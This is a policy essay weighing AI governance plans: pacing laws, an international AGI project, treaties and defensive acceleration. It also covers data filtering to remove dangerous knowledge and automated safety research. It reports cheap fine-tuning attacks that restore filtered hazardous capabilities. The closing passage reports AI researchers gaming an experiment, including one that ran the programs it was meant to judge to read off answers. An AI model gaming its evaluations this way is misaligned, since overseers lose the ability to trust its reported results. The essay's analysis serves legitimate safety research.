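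Karpf's best point is that the evaluators would struggle to stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because a government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who sits at the next desk with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. If Anthropic's own funders pay the evaluators more, the evaluators lose their independence that way instead. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

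He wrote this in September, and the November essay addresses part of it. Evaluators with legal backing and testers who can block a training run are much closer to bank supervision. Amodei also says that federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits. These would be odd requests from someone who only wanted protection from competitors. The evaluators have already been of some use. METR, the non-profit that assesses Anthropic, published a finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, but publishing is all it can do. Until Congress acts, all of Anthropic's promises remain what Amodei calls an experiment.

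The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants more caution than Amodei offers, has a different complaint. Anthropic aims to lead the field and so pull other companies towards better safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that leading the field also pulls them towards superintelligence, and that safety practices at the leading companies are still woefully inadequate. He still supports Amodei on state law and liability. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the AI safety community, once Anthropic's closest ally, is increasingly critical of the company.

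*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a generally chilly reception outside Anthropic, which seems too strong. On the day Amodei published, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

The main objection a supporter of a joint project can make to pacing is that the race would continue. If one company is two months ahead and both must wait 75 days, it is still about two months ahead afterwards, and its rival has a strong reason to hurry through whatever the law doesn't slow. The staff of a single project could stop without worrying about being overtaken. They could also share safety results and agree on a delay without breaking competition law, whereas Amodei concedes that some useful kinds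 of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

A law that binds every company removes much of this advantage, because companies don't break competition law by obeying a compulsory wait. Amodei's last principle would even let regulators hold a model back indefinitely, provided they could tell whether its safety had kept up with its capabilities. A joint project would need to make the same judgement, but it would have to persuade its own board rather than a company's lawyers. One large practical advantage of pacing is that Congress could start without founding a new organisation.

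### Keeping development spread out

Some people oppose a joint project because its success could concentrate too much power. If a single organisation developed AGI and everyone else had to stop, whoever controlled that organisation could have more power than any government has ever had. In his Forethought note, MacAskill lists concentration of power among his main hesitations about an international project, compared with well-regulated private companies. The others are that such an arrangement would be very unusual and that a bureaucracy might make worse decisions.

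Separate companies don't necessarily prevent this concentration of power. Scher and colleagues argue that on the present path, between one and ten people in a private company might control an aligned superintelligence, with hardly any public oversight. Whether they are right depends on how an intelligence explosion would go. If a lead of a few months becomes decisive, one of five competing companies ends up in control, though nobody chose it. If progress levels off, all five stay near the frontier and limit each other's power, and replacing them with a monopoly would remove a useful safeguard.

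Scher and colleagues say that the default path carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism than their treaty would, even though the treaty centralises chips and tracks researchers. Six months earlier, Barnett and Scher had rated the risk of lasting bad government as medium under both a lightly regulated industry and a halt. They may have changed their minds, or they may be assuming, as they also say, that light regulation won't last and something worse will follow. Either way, MIRI's work is weak evidence that private competition carries an especially high risk of authoritarianism. It is better evidence against a national monopoly, for which Barnett and Scher rated the risk of lasting bad government as high.

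Another argument for several developers is that they can try different approaches to safety. Suppose four companies each try a different method, and each method independently has a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%, compared with 30% for a project that uses only one method. But if all four companies build powerful AI at the same time and a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, all four methods have to work, and the chance of that is under 1%.

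Variety is valuable only if the companies whose methods fail find out in time and adopt the one that works. Amodei thinks good practices do spread, because a company that publishes its safety methods and uses them to recruit people puts pressure on the others, but this takes months or years. A joint project could get the same benefit by funding several teams with different methods and holding back deployment until one succeeded, much like the network of laboratories that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest. Its managers would have to avoid picking a favourite early, which large organisations often fail to do.

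A joint project would also be an attractive target for theft. It would put the best model, the best algorithms and many of the best researchers in one place, and intelligence services around the world would want to break in. With several companies, however, a thief can choose the weakest. If six companies each have an independent 5% chance of losing a frontier model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. A single project would be safer than that even if it were four times as likely as a typical company to lose its model. Anthropic recently found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which suggests how much a determined attacker might find elsewhere.

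A stolen model would do more harm if it came from a joint project, because the project's model would be well ahead of any other. MacAskill proposes, if it proves technically feasible, to encrypt the model's weights and give each of the nine founding countries a part, so that at least six would have to agree to decrypt them. He means this partly as protection against the United States, which would host half of the data centres. It seems less useful against thieves once the model is in daily use, because the project's chips then need decrypted weights to run it.

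### Defence in place of control

People who want development to stay spread out need another way to deal with dangerous capabilities. One option is *defensive acceleration*, which Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in 2023. Barnett and Scher describe it as investing heavily in defensive technologies to counter offensive uses. It closely resembles Ord's weaker version of differential development, and it avoids the hardest question about every plan so far, which is who has the power to veto development.

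Scher and colleagues are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because some technologies are much easier to attack with than to defend against, and biological weapons may be one. They add that effective defences can arrive too late. It may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but AI will probably be able to break into them before that work is finished. They also expect superintelligence to produce kinds of weapon that nobody has thought of yet, at least one of which will have no good defence.

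The last prediction is hard to test, but the rest is persuasive. Faster defence reduces many risks and is worth funding under any of these plans. It helps least with an AI system that its own developer cannot control, since better vaccines and patched networks don't change the system's goals. Somebody who thinks that risk is small can reasonably stop at defensive acceleration, but anyone who thinks it is large will want someone to have the power to stop a training run, and must then decide whom to trust with it.

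### MacAskill's comparison of the alternatives

MacAskill argues for trusting an international project by comparing it with what would realistically happen without one. He considers a project run by the United States alone, regulated private companies, and a global project led by the United Nations. He tentatively concludes that an international project led by democracies is the best feasible option.

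He argues that, compared with an American project, a joint project would make it harder for any one country to use AI to set up a dictatorship. Leaders of democracies seldom want to be dictators, he reasons, and each member would insist on checks because it feared the others. Pooled resources might also give the project a longer lead, leaving it more room to pause and less pressure to build dangerous military systems. But it would be more bureaucratic. It could fall behind competitors, or make a bad decision and lose control of its AI. More parties would also have to keep its secrets.

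How far partners could restrain the United States depends on the voting rules. The United States would have a majority and could decide most things by itself, but MacAskill lists the AI's *alignment targets*, the basic values and aims that developers train into it, among the major decisions that need other founders' consent. The United States could therefore run the project from day to day but could not decide alone whose interests a superintelligence would serve. If the rule holds when those decisions are made, this is a substantial improvement on a US-only project.

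A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, which would reduce the danger of a race or a war. MacAskill thinks it is much less feasible, would require more concessions to authoritarian countries and could get stuck in the Security Council. His own plan leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it, although China could join later. MIRI assumes the opposite in its treaty, which makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council. Under the treaty they would agree to stop building something, which may be easier for rivals than building it together.

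MacAskill compares ways of developing AGI and does not include a halt among them, while Barnett and Scher compare ways of avoiding disaster from AGI and do not include a joint project. MacAskill's list will seem natural to someone who thinks that AGI is coming regardless and that people can probably align it with a few well-timed pauses, but someone who thinks alignment may take decades will not much care which of his options is chosen.

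The hardest comparison to decide is between an international project and regulated companies. MacAskill thinks a project with a monopoly would reduce racing, leave more time to deal with misaligned AI and probably keep its secrets better, but would also concentrate power and reduce innovation. He wrote that in January 2026, when American regulation was fairly weak. If Congress passed a law like the one Amodei outlined in November, with blocking powers and a compulsory wait, companies could get some of the extra time without a monopoly. The project would still have one clear advantage, a lead over developers outside the law's reach that is long enough to use for safety work.

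## Whether dangerous capabilities can be held back while helpful ones advance

A selective project is worth having only if developers can make AI much better at forecasting or medicine without also making it much better at AI research. If these abilities always improved together, governments would have to allow both or forbid both, and an exclusive project would make more sense.

### Do capabilities rise together?

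In the general-purpose models that companies sell, different capabilities mostly advance together. Epoch AI compared how the same models rank on different benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the models rank in exactly the same order on both. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

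Statisticians can also estimate how much of the variation in scores a single hidden quantity would explain. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that one weighted sum of the scores captured 79.4% of the variation among 96 versions of frontier models, each scored on the same 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half, perhaps because its tests were more varied, including watching videos and operating a computer.

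Epoch's capabilities index turns this common quantity into a number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

With a slope of 1, a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. A computer finds the capabilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes (α) that best fit all the known scores. Ho and Denain's group accept that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Lewis (2026) adds in *General capability* that the size of the gaps between models depends on the curve Epoch assumed. The index therefore shows fairly well which of two models is more capable, but it can't show that research ability grew half as fast as forecasting ability.

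Some of the correlation exists because newer models are better at everything, but most of it remains after adjusting for release date or model scale. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is so uncertain that the true fall could be zero. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar adjustment for the scale of older open models. According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

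Still, this doesn't show that the abilities are inseparable. Suppose every school in a country teaches both French and mathematics. Pupils with more years of schooling will do better at both, and a statistician will find one strong factor behind their scores, but a school could teach only French. AI companies likewise train their models in many skills together, because their customers want models that can do everything.

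Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, and a developer can only raise everything at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch found a slight hint of the contingent world in a second, much weaker pattern in the scores, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 were unusually good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on coding.

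The data also leave out most of the specialised systems that would show whether some capabilities can advance without others. A program that plays Go at a superhuman level can't take a law exam, so it isn't included in the comparison. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field.

The correlations show what to expect when nobody tries to separate the abilities. A company that trains an ordinary large model in the hope of good forecasts will probably get one that is also better at AI research. To find out whether a developer could prevent that, somebody has to deliberately train a model to be much better at forecasting than at AI research.

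### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text that might help somebody make a biological weapon. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents. In one version, they then ran some of the flagged documents through a small AI classifier to choose which to keep. The stricter version dropped all flagged documents, 8–9% of the total.

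The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on a harder version of a dangerous-biology test, in which they could not compare the possible answers. This shows that a developer can separate hazardous biological knowledge from general ability at this scale. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents only made it as bad as an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The model filtered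 by word lost a little knowledge of biology and hardly any of other sciences.

Keeping the knowledge out is harder. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose developers had added safeguards after training. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing time. They think anyone with a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

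They also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences and could one day help someone design a pathogen. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more the filter hurt its performance on viruses. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of that performance for at most about $80, even for the largest model.

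Better methods make a capability harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and then, once every 50 training steps, used some of it to push the model towards worse predictions. Undoing this in a model with a billion parameters took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. But that amount is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model originally, so needing it would barely slow down a company that wanted the capability back.

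An experiment with chess helps to explain why missing skills return so easily. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which no king was ever in check, and the models still learnt most of what they needed to respond to one. When a check occurred in a new game, they ranked the player's actual move above every other legal reply in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. The filtered models were worse at telling which replies were legal, but after 3,072 examples, the probability that one of them gave to legal replies to a knight's check rose from 57% to 90%.

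A developer who wants to keep a dangerous skill for trusted users could store it in a removable part of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, text on each subject always updated that subject's module and only sometimes updated the rest of the network. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject, so one training run could replace five. An international project could keep the complete model and give everyone else a version without the dangerous modules.

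This would be a stronger separation than companies use now. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. The general version refuses or blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, but the underlying model can still do them.

### Why AI research skill is harder to leave out

Few customers need to know how to make a virus more infectious, so a model without that knowledge is still useful to most of them. Removing the ability to do AI research would make a model much less useful, because that research consists largely of reading papers, writing programs, designing experiments and interpreting numbers, which companies sell models to do.

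A developer could still remove machine-learning papers and code for training models from a model's training data. But O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when someone included it in the question. Most machine-learning papers are public, so a model with strong general programming and mathematics skills could look up the ones it needed, much as a good physicist can move into AI by reading for a few months.

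In the closest experiment to removing a research skill, Marosi and Antal removed most of the text about the programming language Rust from a model's training data. The model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on only 3% of the usual amount of Rust. It still wrote programs that compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. They then trained it on ordinary text, including Rust, for a further 13% of its original training. Its rate rose to 37%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model, which was also trained further. Knowledge of other programming languages presumably accounts for much of this performance.

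None of these experiments removed programming as a whole. Roland and colleagues put Lisp in a separate module but left the other languages in the main network. It is hard to see how anyone could remove all programming ability from a model and still sell it as a general assistant.

The experiments are also tiny compared with the threshold in the proposed rule. Training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, so a run at MacAskill's threshold of 10²⁷ would be more than 40,000 times larger. Extrapolating that far is risky, and the trends conflict. Rathi and Radford found that filtering damages larger models more, but that they need a smaller share of their training data to recover. In the protein models, that share rose with model size. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering only delays a skill and that regaining it gets easier as the model improves in general. If that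 holds for AI research, filtering would be least effective in the most capable models, where governments would need it most.

Filtering text also doesn't stop a model from learning skills by practice. Developers now teach much of a model's programming ability after the main stage of training, by rewarding it when its code passes tests. Companies have to build these practice tasks, so a regulator could inspect them to see whether any reward a model for speeding up the training of other models.

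So the forecasting company in the earlier example could comply with a selective rule in good faith. It could leave machine-learning papers out of the training data and avoid rewarding its system for AI engineering, which would probably make the system a weaker research agent. That weakness wouldn't last if somebody stole the model and trained it further. And a company that wanted a research agent would have no reason to do any of this.

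### How far AI research was automated by late 2026

MacAskill's two-part rule suits a world in which nobody has yet meaningfully automated AI research. By mid-2026, it was already doubtful that this was still true. The Decoder reports that developers at Anthropic were producing eight times as much code as before the company had coding agents, and that in a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Anthropic thinks both figures are too high.

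Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On 8% of the contributors' days in the second quarter of 2026, the estimate for the day's work exceeded 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because people with AI write things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write.

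Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what eight times as much code implies. Suppose a researcher spends half the day on code and half on everything else, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, spending the whole day on the other work would only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore means that AI has also sped up the other work, that it has partly replaced that work, or that much of the new code is worth less than the old. Under one set of assumptions, METR's note (2026) puts the gain in a researcher's total output at 2.3 to 2.7 times. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

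Anthropic said in its report on Claude Mythos that the overall gain to its research was "well short of" twofold. That could be true even if each researcher works twice as fast, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Redwood Research argues that AI can write a very high share of the code and still produce a gain of less than twofold, since much of that code has little value.

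Controlled trials, the obvious way to settle this, are getting harder to run. METR pays software developers $50 an hour to do some of their tasks with AI and some without. In February 2026, it reported that many now refuse to take part because they don't want to do half of their work without AI, and that 30–50% of participants admit to holding back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore misses the people and tasks that AI helps most.

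Companies have also struggled with their own thresholds. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR noted that the company's models had nearly reached the top score on most of the autonomy tests. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers and did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. According to the company, AI had met that threshold by late November.

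A law that assumed AI could not yet meaningfully automate AI research would have gone out of date in about four months. Read literally, a ban on AI that does so would now cover products that many thousands of programmers use every day. Legislators could exempt those products and ban only improvements, but then almost any better coding assistant might be covered. A more realistic target is automation of the research work that people still did in 2026, such as choosing which problems to work on and judging whether a result is important. If a selective project started now, several companies would already have much of the capability it was meant to monopolise. It would have to either buy or take over their most capable research agents or accept that it was limiting only the next advance in capability.

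### Can safety research advance without advancing capability?

The best-known cautionary example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed for modern AI in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted AI systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't write down. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. A second program learnt to predict these choices, and the robot learnt to behave in ways that program predicted the person would prefer. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach the robot a backflip.

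Five years later OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later that year OpenAI used the same approach to make ChatGPT. A technique that began as safety research had turned language models into a product that millions of people wanted to pay for, and the money went into larger models.

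RLHF added little knowledge to GPT-3, and the trained models did slightly worse on some academic tests, but the training made the existing knowledge easy to use. Christiano has since argued that companies would soon have found this or something similar without help from safety researchers, which seems right, since a model that doesn't follow instructions is hard to sell. As a rough test, the case suggests that companies will fund safety work themselves if it makes a product better at following instructions and more pleasant to use, and that a joint project funding such work will mostly be paying for capability.

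In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score based on ordinary benchmarks, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark tracked it. Scores on tests of truthfulness and moral judgement had correlations of roughly 0.8 with capability. A company could therefore claim progress on safety by training a larger model without changing its safety methods. Safety scores on tests of hazardous knowledge had a strong negative correlation with capability, because more capable models knew more dangerous science.

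This study shows that a truthfulness benchmark is a poor measure of safety research if more capable models score better on it. It doesn't show that research on truthfulness makes models more capable, although people sometimes take it as evidence that safety and capability can't be separated. The correlations also come from models whose developers were mostly trying to improve everything, so they have the same weakness as the ones Epoch and Zhu calculated.

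*Deep Ignorance* has since shown that deliberate work can break one of these links. Its filtered models kept their general ability but lost most of their hazardous knowledge, as measured by questions from the same family of tests that Ren and colleagues had used. Filtering, suppression and removable modules are all safety research that makes a model less able to do something, so companies would not adopt them to win customers.

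Even this work could be used to strengthen the capabilities it is meant to remove. Rathi and Radford built a classifier that picks out medical text so that a developer can remove it, but another developer could use it to find and add more medical text. A tool for finding the data that teaches models to do AI research would help anyone trying to build a research agent, so a joint project should probably keep that tool private.

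### Forecasting as a test case

Forecasting, one of the helpful capabilities on MacAskill's list, makes a good test because its results are easy to score. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 on that question. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

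In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model on ForecastBench, its continuing forecasting test, scored 0.101 after adjustment for question difficulty (lower is better). *Superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, scored 0.081. Language models were already ahead of the general public and were improving by about 0.016 a year. If improvement stayed linear, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, though the institute's range for that date ran from December 2025 to January 2028.

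Most of that improvement in forecasting was a by-product of general AI progress. The best model in the 2025 results was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had not built for forecasting. On this evidence, a government that did nothing would still get good forecasts from AI at about the same time as it got good AI programmers.

But deliberate effort can bring the date forward. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a small model with 14 billion parameters on prediction-market questions whose answers were already known. It matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, and its probabilities were much more reliable. Training it took far less computation than any threshold a selective project might use.

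This is encouraging for differential development, but it slightly weakens MacAskill's argument against a general cap. If a small model with special training can forecast about as well as a large general one, a cap would hold back forecasting less than he fears. The advantage may not last, because the next general model can overtake the specialized one, and a small model may do worse on questions that call for broad knowledge, such as how a war will end. Governments could test this cheaply by paying to give models of several sizes the same special training.

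### What a legal definition would need

MacAskill thinks courts can punish deliberate violations without an exact list of forbidden capabilities. Even if that's true, an honest company still needs to know when it has broken the rule, and "meaningfully improves the automation of AI R&D" is too vague for that. A workable definition would need a measurement, and the most natural one is how much faster a research team gets results when it uses the system.

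Lines of code would be a bad measure of results, for the reasons Kwa and Redwood Research give. A better test would set each team a real research problem, such as training a small model to a given standard with as little computation as possible, and give every team the same number of chips. The problems would have to be secret and new each year, because models already score close to the maximum on the tests that companies relied on. If teams with the old tools took ten weeks on average and teams with the new system took five, the system would have doubled the speed of research.

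Each new model should be compared with the best system available on a fixed date. If the law instead allowed each model to speed up research by up to 20% over its predecessor, a company could release five models in a row, each with a 15% gain, and legally double the speed of research (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). Using a fixed date also avoids METR's problem with volunteers, since they would work with last year's AI rather than without AI.

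The definition must also cover what other people could turn the system into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before publishing the models' weights, the company fine-tuned the larger one as an attacker might, and that it did not reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology or cyberattacks. Inspectors could run the same kind of test for AI research ability, with a budget that depends on how the company plans to release the model. A model with published weights might have to stay below the line after a million dollars of extra training. One that never leaves the company's servers could face an easier test, provided the servers were secure.

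A simple exam would not show how quickly a model could learn a dangerous skill. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that had never learnt a certain skill and scored close to the minimum on it. Their scores correctly predicted which model would learn the skill with less training 53% of the time, little better than guessing. Predictions based on how well a normal model of the same general ability would perform at the skill were right 85% of the time. A filtered model that fails every test of AI research may need only a few days of training to pass them.

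Crossing the line by accident should probably not be a crime. If the forecasting company's system turns out to be excellent at AI engineering, the law could require the company to report it within days, block customers from using it that way, and let inspectors check that its own staff aren't using it to build the next model. The crime would be hiding the result or using the system for AI research anyway. Prosecutors would then have to prove concealment or forbidden use, which courts understand, and companies would have less reason to avoid testing their systems for this ability.

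All of this would be slow and expensive. A trial with real research teams takes weeks, and people differ so much in ability that even with 20 teams in each group, it could easily miss a 15% improvement. A doubling would be much easier to detect, so legislators would have to set the threshold at a large gain and accept several smaller gains below it. The choice of starting date would then matter about as much as the choice of threshold.

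## Whether slower capability progress gives safety time to catch up

Delaying a dangerous capability is worthwhile only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. A simple hypothetical model shows when a delay would make AI safer.

Let C be the capability of the best AI systems, which starts at 0 and grows by v units a year. At a level C* they become dangerous. Safety knowledge, S, grows by a + bC units a year. Here a is work that needs no advanced model, such as theory, and bC is what researchers learn by studying the models they have, which increases as the models get stronger. AI reaches the danger point after C*/v years, and its average capability on the way there is C*/2, so by then

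S = (C*/v)(a + bC*/2).

With a = b = 1 and C* = 4, halving the speed of capability progress from 1 to 0.5 doubles safety knowledge S from 12 to 24, but only if safety researchers keep working at their old pace. If the project's secrecy and approval rules also halve their pace, S stays at 12.

The timing of a pause also matters. A one-year pause adds 1 unit of safety work at the start and 5 at the danger point. If AI would be safe only with 20 units, a project could get there either by slowing everything to 60% of full speed, which delays the danger point by 2.7 years, or by going at full speed and pausing for 1.6 years at the danger point.

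That unrealistically assumes researchers never run out of things to learn from the same model. If what they learn from it halves each year, from 4 units to 2 and then 1, and theory adds 1 unit a year, a pause at the danger point adds 5 units in its first year, 3 in its second and 2 in its third. Closing the gap would then take two years, and a much longer pause would add little except theory.

A late pause also requires knowing where the danger point is. If it is at 3, a project that planned to stop at 4 would pass it with 7.5 units, while one that had slowed to 0.6 from the start would have 12.5. A project that is unsure should probably slow down somewhat in advance, even if it saves most of its delay for the end.

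### Would an earlier pause have taught anyone much?

In the model's terms, Amodei thinks b matters far more than a. He says pausing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the time. AI models at the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight, and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before they reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

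He gives no figures for this, and as the head of an AI company he had other reasons to dislike a pause in 2023. The comparison with bacteria is also too strong. Christiano and colleagues developed their method of learning from human preferences on simulated robots in 2017, and O'Brien and colleagues learnt much about removing dangerous knowledge from models far smaller than the best models of 2023. But some problems appear only in capable agents. For example, nobody could have studied how a swarm of AI agents tries to hack its own grader before such swarms existed.

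There is also a political reason to save a pause for later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

The most detailed recent plan for a slowdown, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), combines a gradual delay with a late pause. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, who worked on the plan, wants development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). According to a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, AI's cognitive abilities would almost stop improving around 2035, when AI matched the top human experts at nearly all tasks. If b is large, it makes sense to pause at that level for several years, although the AI might already be able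 to do serious harm.

### Research that more people cannot speed up

Nate Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, argues that some safety work has to happen in sequence. In his deliberately simple example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those person-years in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them.

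If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish all four long pieces at the same time. If a research programme completed all 900 person-years of parallel work but made AGI arrive two years sooner, the long pieces would be unfinished when AGI arrived, which Soares calls a death sentence. He was arguing against researchers who defend work that advances capabilities by saying it advances alignment more.

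He thinks observing how models behave is mostly parallel work, because many people can do it at once, while work that needs the right concepts is more sequential. In his view, mathematical analysis and quantum physics both had to wait for a new generation who grew up with the half-finished theory and were young enough to replace it.

If he is right, the safety-only project is seriously limited, because its money could hire people for the 900 person-years but could not shorten the 25-year pieces. Only a delay in capabilities gives those pieces more time. The case for waiting until late to pause is also weaker, because a year of theory is worth the same whenever it happens. A pause in 2023 would have helped the slowest part of the work as much as a pause just before AGI.

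Soares made up the numbers, and nobody has shown that any problem in alignment needs 25 years. One reader objected that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential, and that extra effort has greatly sped up engineering during wars. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because researchers do not know what a solution would involve even in principle. Hiring more engineers speeds up a project only once someone understands the basic principles, so the disagreement seems to be about whether alignment has reached that point.

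AI changes the argument because AI researchers can think faster as well as run in many copies. Suppose a 25-year research project consists of 20 years of thinking and five years of waiting for experiments. AI that thinks ten times as fast would cut it to seven years, while a million extra copies at human speed might not shorten it at all. Adding copies has limits even when the work can be done in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to divide, coordinate and combine their work. Systems that manage teams of AI agents are one such means and are still improving.

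Another reader of Soares's post thought people might not need a complete theory. Practical methods that work for the next generation of AI may be enough, if that generation can then help align the one after it. This would work only while the methods stayed ahead of capabilities, which depends on how good AI is at safety research.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Automation does not help safety catch up if it speeds up capability and safety research equally. In the model above, making both ten times as fast leaves S at 12, but AI reaches the danger point in about five months instead of four years. If safety research becomes only five times as fast, S falls to 6.

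The first strong evidence on what AI can contribute to safety research came in April 2026 from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and Claude has to train a stronger model on those labels without teaching it the weak model's mistakes. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if all the labels had been correct.

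Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The AI researchers proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results in a forum. They reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000.

The methods did not always work on other tasks and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code, and the second best made results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but the same result would be expected if the method exploited quirks of two small models.

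Some of the AI researchers also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak teacher. Another found that it could run the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the answer. People caught these tricks and disqualified the entries.

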